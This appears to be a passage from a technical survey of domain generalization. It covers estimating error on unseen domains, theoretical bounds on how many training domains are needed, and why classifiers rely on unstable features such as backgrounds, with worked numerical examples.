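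Measuring variation between domains requires several error rates, each from a domain that the classifier has not seen. The leave-one-domain-out test gives one for each domain held back. As Leinonen and colleagues point out, the test slightly overestimates the final classifier's error on average, because each classifier it tests learns from one domain fewer. Splitting the data into more parts can't remove this bias, since that would take new domains.

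Forecasts of performance on a new source can be quite noisy even when whole sources are left out for testing. In the electrocardiogram study, randomly splitting the pooled data gave forecasts of AUROC on a new source with a root-mean-square error of 0.062 for logistic regression and 0.159 for the residual network. Leaving out whole sources reduced these errors only to 0.045 and 0.137.

### Forecasting the error on the next domain

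Suppose a leave-one-domain-out test on three domains gives errors of 4%, 6% and 8%. The mean is 6% and the standard deviation $s$ is 2 points. A 95% prediction interval, meant to contain the error on one further domain, is

$$\bar e \pm t_{k-1}\, s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}},$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean and $t_{k-1}$ is a multiplier from Student's $t$ distribution, which allows for the fact that $s$ is itself an estimate. With three domains $t = 4.30$, and the interval is 6% plus or minus about 10 points. With eight domains of the same spread $t = 2.36$, and the margin shrinks to about 5 points. Even with unlimited domains it would stay near 4 points, because the domains really do differ.

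This prediction interval is wider than a confidence interval for the mean, which people sometimes report in its place. A confidence interval measures how precisely the mean is known and, as *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* stresses, gives no information about the spread around the mean. For eight domains, the confidence interval would be 6% plus or minus 1.7 points, about a third as wide as the prediction interval.

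The calculation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution across domains. With three domains, it gives an interval from −4% to 16%, but an error rate can't be negative. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, observe that researchers usually assume normality between settings for convenience. In their simulations, AUROC was often skewed across settings, and its log-odds were closer to normal. Doing the three-domain calculation in log-odds and converting back gives an interval from 1% to 28%. This removes the negative values but raises the upper end by 12 points, and three results are far too few to show which scale is right.

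The margin also depends on the choice of multiplier, $t$. Snell's group use a formula with $k-2$ degrees of freedom instead of $k-1$, which *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes as ad hoc. This hardly changes the margin for eight domains, but for three it raises $t$ to 12.7 and the margin to 29 points.

Three domains give only a very rough estimate of how much errors vary between domains. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 1.0 to 12.6 points. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends reporting such a confidence interval alongside the prediction interval, which does not convey this uncertainty.

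The formula also assumes that the error rates are independent, but leave-one-domain-out error rates are not, because the training sets overlap. An unusual domain affects its own result as the test set and the other two results as part of the training set. The domains may also be related, like hospitals that buy scanners from the same company, or may not resemble the places where people will use the classifier.

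Andrews and colleagues avoid the normality assumption. They train on $r$ of the $n$ available domains, test on each of the others, repeat for every choice of training domains, and pool the errors. If domains are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the error on a new domain is at or below the $\tau$ quantile of the pool is at least

$$\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}.$$

The worst error seen across a few domains is a weak guide to the next one. For classifiers trained on one domain at a time, three domains guarantee only a 50% chance that the next error will be no higher than the worst seen. Eight domains guarantee 78%, and 39 are needed to guarantee 95%. Adding examples per domain doesn't change these percentages, though it may lower the errors.

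Andrews and colleagues studied 44 domains, each a group of people who had put a value on gambles. Within most groups, a random forest (a flexible method that averages many decision trees) predicted these values slightly better than standard economic models. But on new groups, its error could be much larger than theirs. The 81% interval for normalized transfer error ran from 1.02 to 6.42 for the forest and from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model. Thirty of the groups came from a single paper, which makes the assumption that the domains are independent questionable, but treating each paper as one domain gave similar results.

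### What to report

A useful report gives the in-domain error and the error on each new domain separately, with the number of examples behind each, so that readers can calculate differences, ratios or log-odds themselves. It should also state how many training domains there were and how the researchers chose the test domains. If they used a domain to choose the model or decide when to stop training, the error on that domain does not count as a result on a new domain.

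An evaluation should give separate rates for misses and false alarms, along with the share of positives in each test, because a change in that share can change the overall error even when both rates stay the same. The error of a classifier trained on the new domain helps show how hard that domain is. Any interval should come with its assumptions and say whether it covers new examples from the same domains or new domains. With only three domains, the three error rates are more informative than an interval that could plausibly extend 10 or 29 points either side.

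For the even-odd test, such a report would include a false-alarm rate for each of the five odd digits. An average of 35% could mean that the classifier was fairly bad on all of them, or that it mistook nearly every 3 and 7 for a 2 and did much better on the rest.

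## How many training domains theory says are needed

Suppose a fifth of all domains are of a kind that breaks a classifier unless that kind appeared in training. If $n$ training domains are drawn at random, the probability that none of them is of this kind is $0.8^n$. That probability is 0.41 for four domains and 0.17 for eight, and it takes 14 domains to bring it under 0.05. It doesn't depend on the number of examples per domain, so adding a million images from the same four domains would leave it at 0.41.

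Rarer kinds of domain require many more training domains. It takes 59 training domains to have a 95% chance of including a kind that makes up 5% of all domains, and 299 for a kind that makes up 1%. With only three training domains, a kind must make up 63% of all domains to have a 95% chance of being included. Covering every kind is harder than including one particular kind. If domains come in five equally common kinds, 14 random draws have a 21% chance of missing at least one.

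### Choosing among many rules

Training also chooses among many candidate rules, so it may keep a bad one that happened to do well on the training domains. A rule that fails on a fifth of all domains has probability $0.8^n$ of succeeding on all $n$ training domains. If there are 1,000 such rules, the probability that at least one succeeds on all of them is at most $1000 \times 0.8^n$. This bound first falls below 0.05 at 45 domains.

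Logistic regression chooses among infinitely many rules, since its weights can take any value, so learning theory measures the variety of the rules instead of counting them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if $x \ge t$" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label, but none of them labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". For linear classifiers, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one. The eight-pair digit experiment has 2,000 features, so the VC dimension there is 2,001.

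In ordinary learning from one domain, the number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension. Dwork and colleagues carry the idea over from examples to domains. For a tolerable error rate $\tau$ and a small share $\gamma$ of domains where the classifier may exceed it, their goal is a classifier $h$ with

$$\Pr_{D\sim\mathcal{P}}[\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \tau] \ge 1-\gamma,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the distribution over domains. A learner, meaning a procedure that turns training data into a classifier, must reach this goal with probability at least $1-\delta$ over its training data. The domain sample complexity is the smallest number of training domains with which some learner can do so, given enough examples from each. Dwork and colleagues assume that at least one available rule has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha$ on every domain, where $\alpha$ is a safety margin. They assume nothing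 else about how the domains are related.

### The domain shattering dimension

The number of domains needed depends on how freely the rules can succeed on some domains while failing on others. A set of rules shatters a group of domains if, for every way of splitting the group in two, some rule has error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every domain in the first part and above $\tau$ on every domain in the second. The domain shattering dimension $d$ is the size of the largest group the rules can shatter.

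A small example has two domains, 2 versus 7 and 2 versus 9, with equal numbers of each digit, and four rules for recognizing a 2. Suppose "has a stroke along the bottom" has an error under 20% in both domains. "Has no closed loop" does as well against 9s but mistakes most 7s for 2s, while "has a rounded top" does as well against 7s but mistakes most 9s for 2s. "Always 2" has an error of 50% in both. With $\tau$ at 30% and $\alpha$ at 10%, the rules produce all four patterns of success and failure, so they shatter the two domains and the dimension is 2. Data from 2 versus 9 alone, however much there is, can't determine whether the bottom-stroke rule or the no-loop rule will work against 7s.

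The dimension is small when domains are alike. Dwork and colleagues prove that it is at most $K$ if the domains fall into $K$ groups and any reasonably good rule has nearly the same error on every domain in a group. For example, a thousand hospitals that fall into three such groups would have a dimension of at most 3.

Domains can be alike in this sense if they share a labelling rule and their inputs overlap enough. If no input is more than twice as common in one domain as in another, no classifier's error rate can more than double between them. Hospitals with similar patients and scanners might come close to meeting this condition. The even-odd digit test doesn't meet it, because odd digits never occur in its training domains.

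Even without any similarity between domains, the dimension is at most of order $v\log(1/\alpha)$ for rules with VC dimension $v$, so any set of rules with a finite VC dimension also has a finite domain sample complexity. For some families of domains, the dimension is that large. With a margin of one percentage point, for example, a construction in the paper gives four domains that simple threshold rules can shatter, although those rules have a VC dimension of only 1. For a linear classifier with 2,000 features, the bound is in the thousands of domains, so it is of little practical help to someone with three hospitals.

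### The worst training domain instead of the average

Pooled training minimizes the average error over the training domains. The learner that Dwork and colleagues analyse minimizes the largest one:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_h \max_{i\le n}\, \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{D_i}(h),$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{D_i}(h)$ is the estimated error on the $i$-th training domain. It is known as the min-max learner.

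To illustrate how pooling can fail, they compare two rules. A steady rule has 30% error on every domain. An uneven rule has no error on half of the domains and 50% error on the rest, for an average of 25%. Given enough domains, pooled training picks the uneven rule because its average error is lower. If errors up to 35% are tolerable, the uneven rule fails on half of all new domains, while the steady rule never fails.

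By this standard, pooled training can do worse with more training domains. If the domains supply equal amounts of data, it picks the steady rule only when more than 60% of them come from the half where the uneven rule does badly. The probability of that is 31% with four training domains and about 2% with 100. The min-max learner picks the steady rule if at least one training domain comes from that half, which has a probability of 94% with four domains. But a single bad domain, such as a hospital with badly mislabelled slides, could also make it pick the wrong rule.

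### How close the bounds come

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the min-max learner's classifier exceeds the tolerable error on a share of new domains that is at most of order

$$\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This assumes accurate error estimates on every training domain, which take a number of examples per domain roughly proportional to the VC dimension.

The proof resembles the calculation with 1,000 bad rules. Dwork and colleagues imagine drawing a second batch of $n$ domains. If a rule passes on the whole first batch but fails often in the second, a random shuffle of all $2n$ domains must have put every failure in the second batch, which is very unlikely. They multiply this probability by the number of patterns of success and failure that the rules can produce on the $2n$ domains. That number is at most $n^{d\log n}$, up to a constant in the exponent, and its logarithm gives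 the $d\log^2 n$ in the bound.

The bound shows how the requirement grows but not how many domains a real project needs, because it contains an unspecified constant. Even if that constant were 1, the bound would allow failure on 48% of new domains with a dimension of 10 and 1,000 training domains. With three or four training domains and a 5% chance of an unlucky sample, the bound is above 100% even for a dimension of 1, so it guarantees nothing. According to the paper, the dimension is also generally difficult to compute.

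Their lower bound shows that no other learner could do much better, because with any method the share of failing domains is at least of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$. This matches the upper bound except for the $\log^2 n$ factor. The proof uses one common domain on which every rule is perfect, and $d$ rare domains that each have two possible versions. No rule does well on both versions, so a learner that hasn't seen a rare domain can only guess which one is in use. If it has seen fewer than half of the rare domains, it will probably guess wrong too often. In this construction, keeping failures to a share $\gamma$ of new domains therefore takes at least $d/(16\gamma)$ training domains, or 40 for a dimension of 32 and a share of 5%.

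This lower bound applies to a slightly enlarged family of domains. The family has to be enlarged because some families have a large dimension but require no training domains. For instance, if no two domains share any inputs, a learner that knows the family in advance can output a single rule that is best on every domain. To rule this out, Dwork and colleagues add the easy domain and an alternative version of each domain in a shattered group. With $\tau$ at 30% and $\alpha$ at 10%, an alternative version takes 71% of its examples from the easy domain and 29% from the original with the labels reversed. The bound also applies to a stricter tolerance, about 22% instead of 30%.

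The authors call the extension mild, and technically it is, because the dimension stays the same. Its relevance to tumour detection is less clear. Pathologists know in advance that no hospital labels healthy tissue as tumour, and a learner could use such knowledge to rule out some alternatives. The lower bound shows that the dimension is the right measure when the learner has no such knowledge.

### When domains disagree about labels

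*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) gives another lower bound. It concerns excess error, the amount by which a classifier's average error over domains exceeds that of the best possible rule. The bound holds even if every training domain supplies unlimited data.

In the hard case, all domains contain the same $m$ inputs, but an input's label can differ between domains, as if it were set in each domain by tossing that input's biased coin. The best single rule gives each input its most common label across domains. Unlimited data from one domain reveals all of that domain's labels, but this is only one toss of each coin, so learning which way the coins lean takes more domains.

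Suppose each input has its usual label in 60% of domains. The best rule predicts the usual label and has an error of 40%. A learner that takes the majority label among five training domains picks the less common label for an input with probability 0.32. Each mistake raises the error on that input from 40% to 60%, so the expected excess error is 6.3 percentage points. With 25 training domains the excess falls to 3.1 points, and with 101 to about 0.4.

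The theorem covers every possible learner. Let $h$ measure how strongly the labels lean, so that each input has its usual label with probability at least $(1+h)/2$. If the set of rules has a VC dimension of at least $m$, and there are at least as many training domains as the VC dimension, then the expected excess error for the worst distribution of domains is at least

$$c\,\min\!\left(\frac{m-1}{nh},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{n}}\right),$$

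where $c$ is a fixed constant that the paper does not specify. When the labels lean only weakly, the square root is the smaller expression, and halving this minimum error takes four times as many domains.

Wang, Wu and Zhang use the theorem to explain why methods had done so poorly on standard benchmarks. The seven datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used have only three to six domains each. On Colored MNIST, the best known method did no better than guessing when the link between colour and label was strong in both training domains and reversed in the test domain. Wang, Wu and Zhang say the theorem predicts that future methods will fail on such datasets too.

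A worst-case bound can't show that a shortage of domains caused this failure. The theorem establishes that for any learner there is some distribution of domains on which it does badly, but the domains in a particular benchmark may not follow such a distribution. For example, the theorem is compatible with a case where every domain has the same inputs and the same labels, so that one domain with unlimited data would be enough. The reversed-colour domain also wasn't drawn at random, so a failure there is weak evidence about average error over random domains. A shortage of domains may well be the cause, but the support for that view comes from the paper's experiments with larger numbers of domains.

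The condition that there be at least as many domains as the VC dimension limits the result less than it seems to, because a learner can always ignore extra domains, so having fewer can't improve the worst case. A more important restriction is that all domains share the same inputs. Wang, Wu and Zhang leave the case where each domain has its own inputs as an open problem. The even-odd digit test is such a case, and each digit has the same label in every domain. Their hard case, which depends on conflicting labels, therefore doesn't describe how that classifier failed.

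### Low average error or low error on nearly every domain

The two lower bounds address different goals. Wang, Wu and Zhang measure average error across domains, while Dwork, Hu and Shao count the domains above a tolerable error. If the average error is $a$, the share of domains with an error above $\tau$ is at most $a/\tau$. An average of 1% therefore means that at most 3.3% of domains can have an error above 30%, while an average of 25% allows up to 83%. Conversely, if the error is at most $\tau$ on all but a share $\gamma$ of domains, the average is at most $\tau+\gamma$. So the choice of goal matters a great deal unless errors are tiny.

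Which goal is better depends on the use. A company that sorts photographs from thousands of sources may care only about its total number of mistakes, so the uneven rule with a 25% average error is better for it than the steady one. But if a diagnostic tool is wrong half the time at one hospital, its accuracy at other hospitals doesn't help that hospital's patients.

There are also upper bounds for average error. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) restates one by Gouk and colleagues for the difference between average error on new domains and measured error on the training domains. Part of the bound depends on how well the rules can fit random labels on a sample with one example from each domain. Extra examples from the same domains don't enlarge this sample, so this part shrinks only as domains are added.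 For rules with a finite VC dimension, it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as the square root in the lower bound.

Wang, Bai and colleagues object that this kind of theory treats domains as single data points. Their bound also accounts for how far each domain's distribution lies from the average over domains, and for the curvature of the inputs' feature space. It assumes a limit on that distance, because they consider unrestricted domain generalization infeasible.

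In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) also want good performance on nearly every domain, but they let a classifier answer with a set of possible labels. A classifier fails on a domain if, for at least one label, the set too often omits that label when it is correct. Estimating the share of failing domains to within $\varepsilon$, for all classifiers at once, takes on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ training domains, where $d$ is now their version of a VC dimension for domains. The number of domains grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ rather than $1/\gamma$ because they estimate a failure rate that may be well above zero, whereas Dwork, Hu and Shao assume that some classifier never fails.

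Tsibulsky and colleagues find that this dimension is infinite for linear rules with two or more features, so no number of training domains guarantees accurate estimates for every rule. The ceiling of order $v\log(1/\alpha)$ also grows without limit as the margin $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, and their definition has no margin. They also measure failure differently, so the margin may not fully explain why their result differs from that ceiling. The dimension becomes finite again if the domains are restricted, for example by requiring the inputs with a given label to follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same shape in every domain, though its centre and overall spread may vary.

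### Domains chosen by an adversary

All of these results assume that the training domains and the new one are random draws from the same distribution. In practice, the training domains are often large research hospitals, and the new domain may be a rural clinic. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops the assumption and lets an adversary choose every domain, including the new one.

No learner can guarantee a low error in this setting. If all the training hospitals are identical and the clinic is quite different, their data may contain nothing useful about it. The goal is therefore relative. On any new domain, the learned classifier must do nearly as well as the worst of the rules that have an error of at most $b$ on every training domain. The comparison is with the worst rule because, without assumptions about the new domain, the training data give no reason to prefer one of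 these rules to another.

On the digits, this guarantee would be true but useless. Foster's even-odd classifier does well on the even digits, and the worst rule that also does well on them is at least as bad as the classifier on odd digits. The classifier therefore already meets the relative goal without any improvement. To make the guarantee useful, someone must choose training domains varied enough to eliminate the rules that would fail.

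The main results of *Rural Readiness* concern the total number of labelled examples rather than the number of domains. Suppose some rule has an error of at most $a$ on all $n$ training domains, with $a$ below $b$. Up to logarithmic factors, the relative goal then takes

$$\frac{b}{(b-a)^2}\; n\,\bigl(v+\log(1/\delta)\bigr)$$

examples in the worst case, where $v$ is again the VC dimension. The factor $n$ arises because each domain may be the only one that exposes a particular group of bad rules, so the learner has to sample all of them thoroughly.

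Fewer training examples are needed if the comparison also includes rules that exceed $b$ on a small share $\gamma$ of the training domains. The factor $n$ then becomes $1/\gamma$, and the total no longer depends on the number of domains. A bad rule now has to fail on many domains, so a learner can detect it by sampling some of them at random. Tolerating failure on 1% of domains replaces $n$ with 100, which helps only if there are more than 100 domains. With three hospitals, the smallest useful tolerance would be a third, but the theorem covers tolerances only up to a quarter.

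Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also apply this result to randomly drawn domains. The min-max learner, as analysed in 2025, needs accurate error estimates on every training domain, so the total number of examples it needs grows with the number of domains. The newer method avoids that growth, but its failure rate on new domains may be higher by about $\gamma$. It still needs as many domains as the shattering dimension requires. For a fixed number of labelled examples, this favours taking a few from each of many domains over taking many from a few.

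Labelled examples from the new domain don't reduce the number of training domains needed in the worst case either, until there are nearly enough examples to learn from that domain alone. In practice a little target data can help a good deal, as the single slide from the fifth Dutch hospital did. The theorem is about the hardest possible domains, and the Dutch hospitals may be much easier.

### Examples per domain

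Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a criterion in which the number of examples needed per domain is a fixed minimum plus a term proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of domains. With the constants in one of the paper's illustrations, this is $50+921/n$, or about 280 examples per domain for four domains and 59 for 100. These figures are too low because the simplified formula leaves out a positive term. The bound it comes from requires about 560 examples per domain for four domains and 91 for 100.

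The minimum of 50 remains however many domains there are. It reflects the data needed to approach each domain's best rule, which Zheng allows to differ between domains. This minimum comes from an upper bound on error, which can show that a certain amount of data is enough but not that learning must fail with less. The bound for new domains also includes a term for their distance from the training domains, which nobody can calculate without data from the new ones. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown how well the criterion predicts what real classifiers need.

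## Why linear classifiers use unstable features, and a test for stability

Classifiers can fail on a new domain even when their training data contains enough information to find a rule that would work there. A standard example is a classifier trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The animal's shape is a stable feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in every domain. The background is an unstable feature because its relation to the label can change. Shape is enough to label every photograph correctly, but training on photographs pooled across domains tends to produce a classifier that does badly on cows in deserts.

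In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (2020), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur found that linear classifiers used an unstable feature that was right only most of the time, even when a flat boundary on the stable features gave the right label every time. They chose such tasks to rule out two familiar explanations. One is that shape is sometimes ambiguous, so the most accurate classifier on the training domains has to use the extra information in the background. The other is that shape is harder to learn than background, so training may produce a classifier that relies on the background. The paper attributes the result to two separate causes, which it calls geometric skew and statistical skew.

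### Geometric skew

Suppose a classifier has a stable feature $x_1$, which is positive for positive examples and negative for negative ones, and an unstable feature $x_2$, which is always 1 or −1 in training. In most training examples, $x_2$ has the same sign as the label. Among these, the examples closest to the boundary $x_1 = 0$ are at $(0.5, 1)$ and $(-0.5, -1)$. In a small minority of training examples, $x_2$ has the opposite sign from the label, and the closest of those are at $(5, -1)$ and $(-5, 1)$.

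The rules "positive if $x_1 > 0$" and "positive if $x_1 + 2x_2 > 0$" both label every training example correctly. The first has a margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, of 0.5. The second has a margin of 1.12, the widest of any linear boundary, so a maximum-margin classifier learns it, even though it gives the unstable feature $x_2$ twice the weight of the stable feature $x_1$. In a new domain where $x_2$ usually has the wrong sign, this classifier mislabels every positive example where $x_2$ has the wrong sign and $x_1$ is below 2.

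The minority examples in this illustration are all far from the boundary. If the training data also had minority examples at $(0.5, -1)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$, the maximum-margin classifier would put no weight on $x_2$. So the problem requires both an unstable feature that usually agrees with the label and a minority that is easier to classify from the stable features than the data as a whole.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that real data is often like this, because a small group contains fewer hard cases. They measure the difficulty of a set of examples by the length of the shortest weight vector that gives each one a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This length grew as they added training examples on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They don't explain the growth, but suspect it occurs because larger samples include rarer and harder examples.

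Let $\kappa$ be the length needed for the minority alone divided by the length needed for all the data, using only stable features. Their theorem bounds the weight $w$ that a maximum-margin classifier gives to an unstable feature with values 1 and −1. In simplified form,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1,$$

on a scale where the nearest example scores 1. In the two-feature example, the minority needs a length of 0.2 and the full data a length of 2, so $\kappa$ is 0.1. The bounds are then 0.37 and 9, and the actual weight is 0.8. Reversing the sign of $x_2$ changes a score by $2w$, or 1.6, which is enough to push an example with a score of 1 across the boundary. When $\kappa$ is 1, the upper bound is zero and the classifier ignores the unstable feature.

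To see the effect on images, the researchers trained maximum-margin classifiers to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They used 50,000 random features of each image, enough for a flat boundary to separate the classes, and added one artificial feature. This feature matched the label in a chosen share of the training images and in none of the test images. Test accuracy fell progressively as that share rose from half to all.

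They saw the same thing in obesity data, where the task was to separate people with lower and higher levels of obesity. In the original data, public transport use was almost unrelated to the label, and a maximum-margin classifier gave it almost no weight and made no errors on the test set. They then drew a biased training sample in which transport use agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The classifier trained on this sample was right for 99.5% of test cases where the two agreed, but only 57.2% where they disagreed. Its error would be about 1.2% for people in the same proportions as the training sample, and 42.8% in a domain where transport use always disagreed with the label.

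This gap is as large as the one in the even-odd digit test, even though the classifier had a perfect alternative. The researchers created the correlation, so the result doesn't show how often such correlations occur in practice.

An unstable feature can also be hard to spot. Another experiment used photographs of cats and dogs tinted blue or green, independently of the label. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training images were green. When every test image was green, a neural network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. The network could predict the label from the difference between the blue and green channels, which in blue images is a slightly dimmed copy of the picture. In green images the difference is a negative of that copy, so a network that uses it gets reversed evidence. The drop in accuracy was smaller when a tenth of the training images were green.

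### Statistical skew

Now suppose the minority examples are just as hard as the rest. The training data contains only the four points $(1, 1)$, $(-1, -1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, where $x_1$ always equals the label and $x_2$ agrees with it in a share $p$ of examples. The maximum-margin classifier gives $x_2$ no weight. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. If it ran forever, logistic regression would approach the same boundary, but in practice training always stops early.

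Nagarajan and colleagues solved this case exactly for the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic one. Starting from zero, the weights after a training time $t$ are

$$w_1 = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt) + \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big],$$
$$w_2 = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt) - \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big].$$

The table gives the values for $p = 0.9$.

| Training time | Stable weight $w_1$ | Unstable weight $w_2$ | Ratio $w_2/w_1$ |
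|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The unstable weight levels off at a nonzero value, $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It matters less over time only because the stable weight keeps growing, and that growth is very slow. Increasing training time from a thousand units to a million only halves the ratio of the unstable weight to the stable weight.

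At the start, all examples have the same loss, so the first steps push each weight in proportion to how strongly its feature correlates with the label on average. For $x_2$ that is $2p-1$, or 0.8. Once the classifier labels the examples correctly, the loss and the steps are small, so undoing the early push takes a very long time. The researchers prove that the ratio falls no faster than $1/\ln t$ in more general tasks too, with a constant that grows with $p$.

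When the ratio is below 1, the classifier makes no errors on the four training points, even if $x_2$ has the wrong sign every time. It can fail in a new domain where the unstable feature is also larger. At $t = 10$, it fails if $x_2$ has the wrong sign and is more than 2.2 times as large as $x_1$. By $t = 1{,}000$, $x_2$ would have to be more than 5.8 times as large.

Statistical skew is hard to observe separately because most real data has both kinds of skew. The researchers isolated it by making two copies of each image, one in which the unstable feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they can't change the maximum-margin boundary. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, neural networks trained with the duplicates were still more vulnerable to changes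 in the unstable feature than networks trained without them. The CIFAR-10 network trained without duplicates was not fully robust either, which the researchers take as a sign of further causes specific to neural networks.

Both skews have possible remedies. Repeating the minority examples removes statistical skew, and a penalty on large weights makes training approach the maximum-margin boundary much faster. For geometric skew, the paper suggests a modified margin that treats minority examples as harder than they are. But repeating examples and modifying the margin both require knowing which examples are in the minority.

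### Unstable features without a margin

A preference for wide margins can't be the whole explanation, since some methods have no such preference. Lim, Kim and Moon analysed linear models trained with squared error in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026). In their model the data falls into clusters, and most examples are in clusters where the unstable feature agrees with the label. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight in the direction of a cluster that holds a share $\pi$ of the data has size

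$$\frac{\pi}{v + \pi},$$

where $v$ is the average variance within clusters.

A cluster holding 45% of the data gets 6.5 times the weight of one holding 5% when the variance is 1, but only 1.2 times the weight when the variance is 0.01. The model therefore gives more weight to the common pattern mainly when examples are widely scattered, as real images usually are. Lim and colleagues also consider a known remedy that penalizes large scores to stop the margin from growing. As the penalty becomes very strong, the boundary approaches the one from squared error, so the classifier can still depend on the unstable feature.

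Researchers have extended this kind of analysis to some nonlinear classifiers. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small neural network trained on data whose label depends on whether two inputs differ, which no linear rule can compute. The data also contains an unstable feature that a linear rule can use. The paper proves that when this unstable feature is correlated with the label as strongly as possible, it eventually suppresses the true one. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), once a classifier has fitted most examples with an unstable feature, it gets little further pressure to learn the stable ones and may overfit the remaining examples.

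### Measuring a feature's effect in each domain

Pooling the training domains hides how much each feature's effect varies between them, which could help to identify unstable features. Foster, Kakade and Salakhutdinov use this variation to choose features. For labels of 1 and −1, they define a feature's effect in a domain $d$ as $\mathbb{E}[X_iY \mid d]$, the average product of feature and label. If the feature is also always 1 or −1, its effect is the share of examples where it agrees with the label minus the share where it disagrees.

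With $n$ training domains, let $\hat\mu_i$ be the mean of a feature's effects and $\hat\sigma_i$ their standard deviation. The T-statistic divides the mean by its standard error:

$$T_i = \frac{\hat\mu_i}{\hat\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}}.$$

A stable feature might agree with the label in 65%, 66%, 64% and 65% of examples in four domains, while an unstable one agrees in 95%, 90%, 55% and 40%.

| Feature | Effects in four domains | Mean | Standard deviation | T |
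|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.30, 0.32, 0.28, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.016 | 37 |
| Erratic | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.535 | 1.5 |

The ordinary greedy method adds the feature that most reduces squared error on the pooled data. With no features, the squared error is 1. Adding a feature with its best pooled weight reduces the error by the square of the feature's mean effect, which is 0.09 for the steady feature and 0.16 for the erratic one, so the method picks the erratic feature.

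With a weight of 0.4, the erratic feature lowers the squared error by 0.56 and 0.48 in the first two domains but raises it by 0.08 and 0.32 in the other two. The steady feature lowers it by 0.08 to 0.10 in all four. If effects are normally distributed across domains, a 95% prediction interval for the steady feature's effect in a fifth domain runs from 0.24 to 0.36, while even the sign of the erratic feature's effect is uncertain.

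Foster's group call their alternative T-greedy. At each step, it calculates every feature's effect on the current model's residual, $Y - w\cdot X$, in each training domain. It adds the feature with the highest T-statistic, gives it a weight based on its mean effect, and repeats. In the example, it picks the steady feature. As written, the rule skips a feature whose effect is consistently negative, although a negative weight would make that feature just as useful. Comparing absolute values of T would fix this.

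The T-statistic also doesn't measure how useful a feature is. Effects of 0.010, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.010 give a T of 24, while effects of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 give only 12. T-greedy would choose the tiny effects first, even though they reduce squared error by only 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for the large ones, so it would probably lose some accuracy on the training domains.

### How far the theorem reaches

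Searching through thousands of features creates another problem, because some unstable ones will look steady by luck. Foster and colleagues prove a bound that allows for this. Besides exact averages within each training domain, they assume that effects vary symmetrically around their true mean $\mu_i$, so a deviation upward is as likely as an equally large one downward. For $F$ features and a failure probability $\delta$, the theorem requires

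$$F \le \frac{\delta}{2}\,e^{n/8}.$$

Then, with probability greater than $1-\delta$, every feature satisfies

$$|\hat\mu_i - \mu_i| \le \frac{\hat\sigma_i}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{4\ln\frac{2F}{\delta}}.$$

The right-hand side uses the variation measured in the training domains, so the bound is tight for steady features and loose for erratic ones. It also places no limit on how large the effects can be. The proof gets by without one because of the symmetry. Reversing the sign of any deviation $Z_k$ leaves its distribution unchanged, so one can treat the sizes as fixed and the signs as coin tosses. Random signs rarely line up well enough to produce a large total:

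$$\Pr\!\left[\frac{(\sum_k Z_k)^2}{\sum_k Z_k^2} > t\right] \le 2e^{-t/2}.$$

The proof then converts this ratio into a T-statistic and adds up the failure probabilities of all the features.

The number of features can grow exponentially with the number of domains, but for $\delta = 0.05$ the condition still requires 30 domains for a single feature and 91 for 2,000 features. The paper's digit-pair experiment has eight training domains, for which the limit is 0.07 features, so the theorem doesn't cover even one. It would cover one feature only if we accepted a 74% chance of failure.

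The method of proof accounts for some of this, but not all. Suppose a feature's effect in each domain is 0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, so its true mean effect is zero and its deviations are symmetric. The chance that it has the same effect in all eight training domains is 1 in 128. Among 2,000 independent features like this, about 16 would do so. Bringing the chance of even one such feature below 5% takes 17 domains, so any theorem that assumes only symmetry needs at least that many for 2,000 features.

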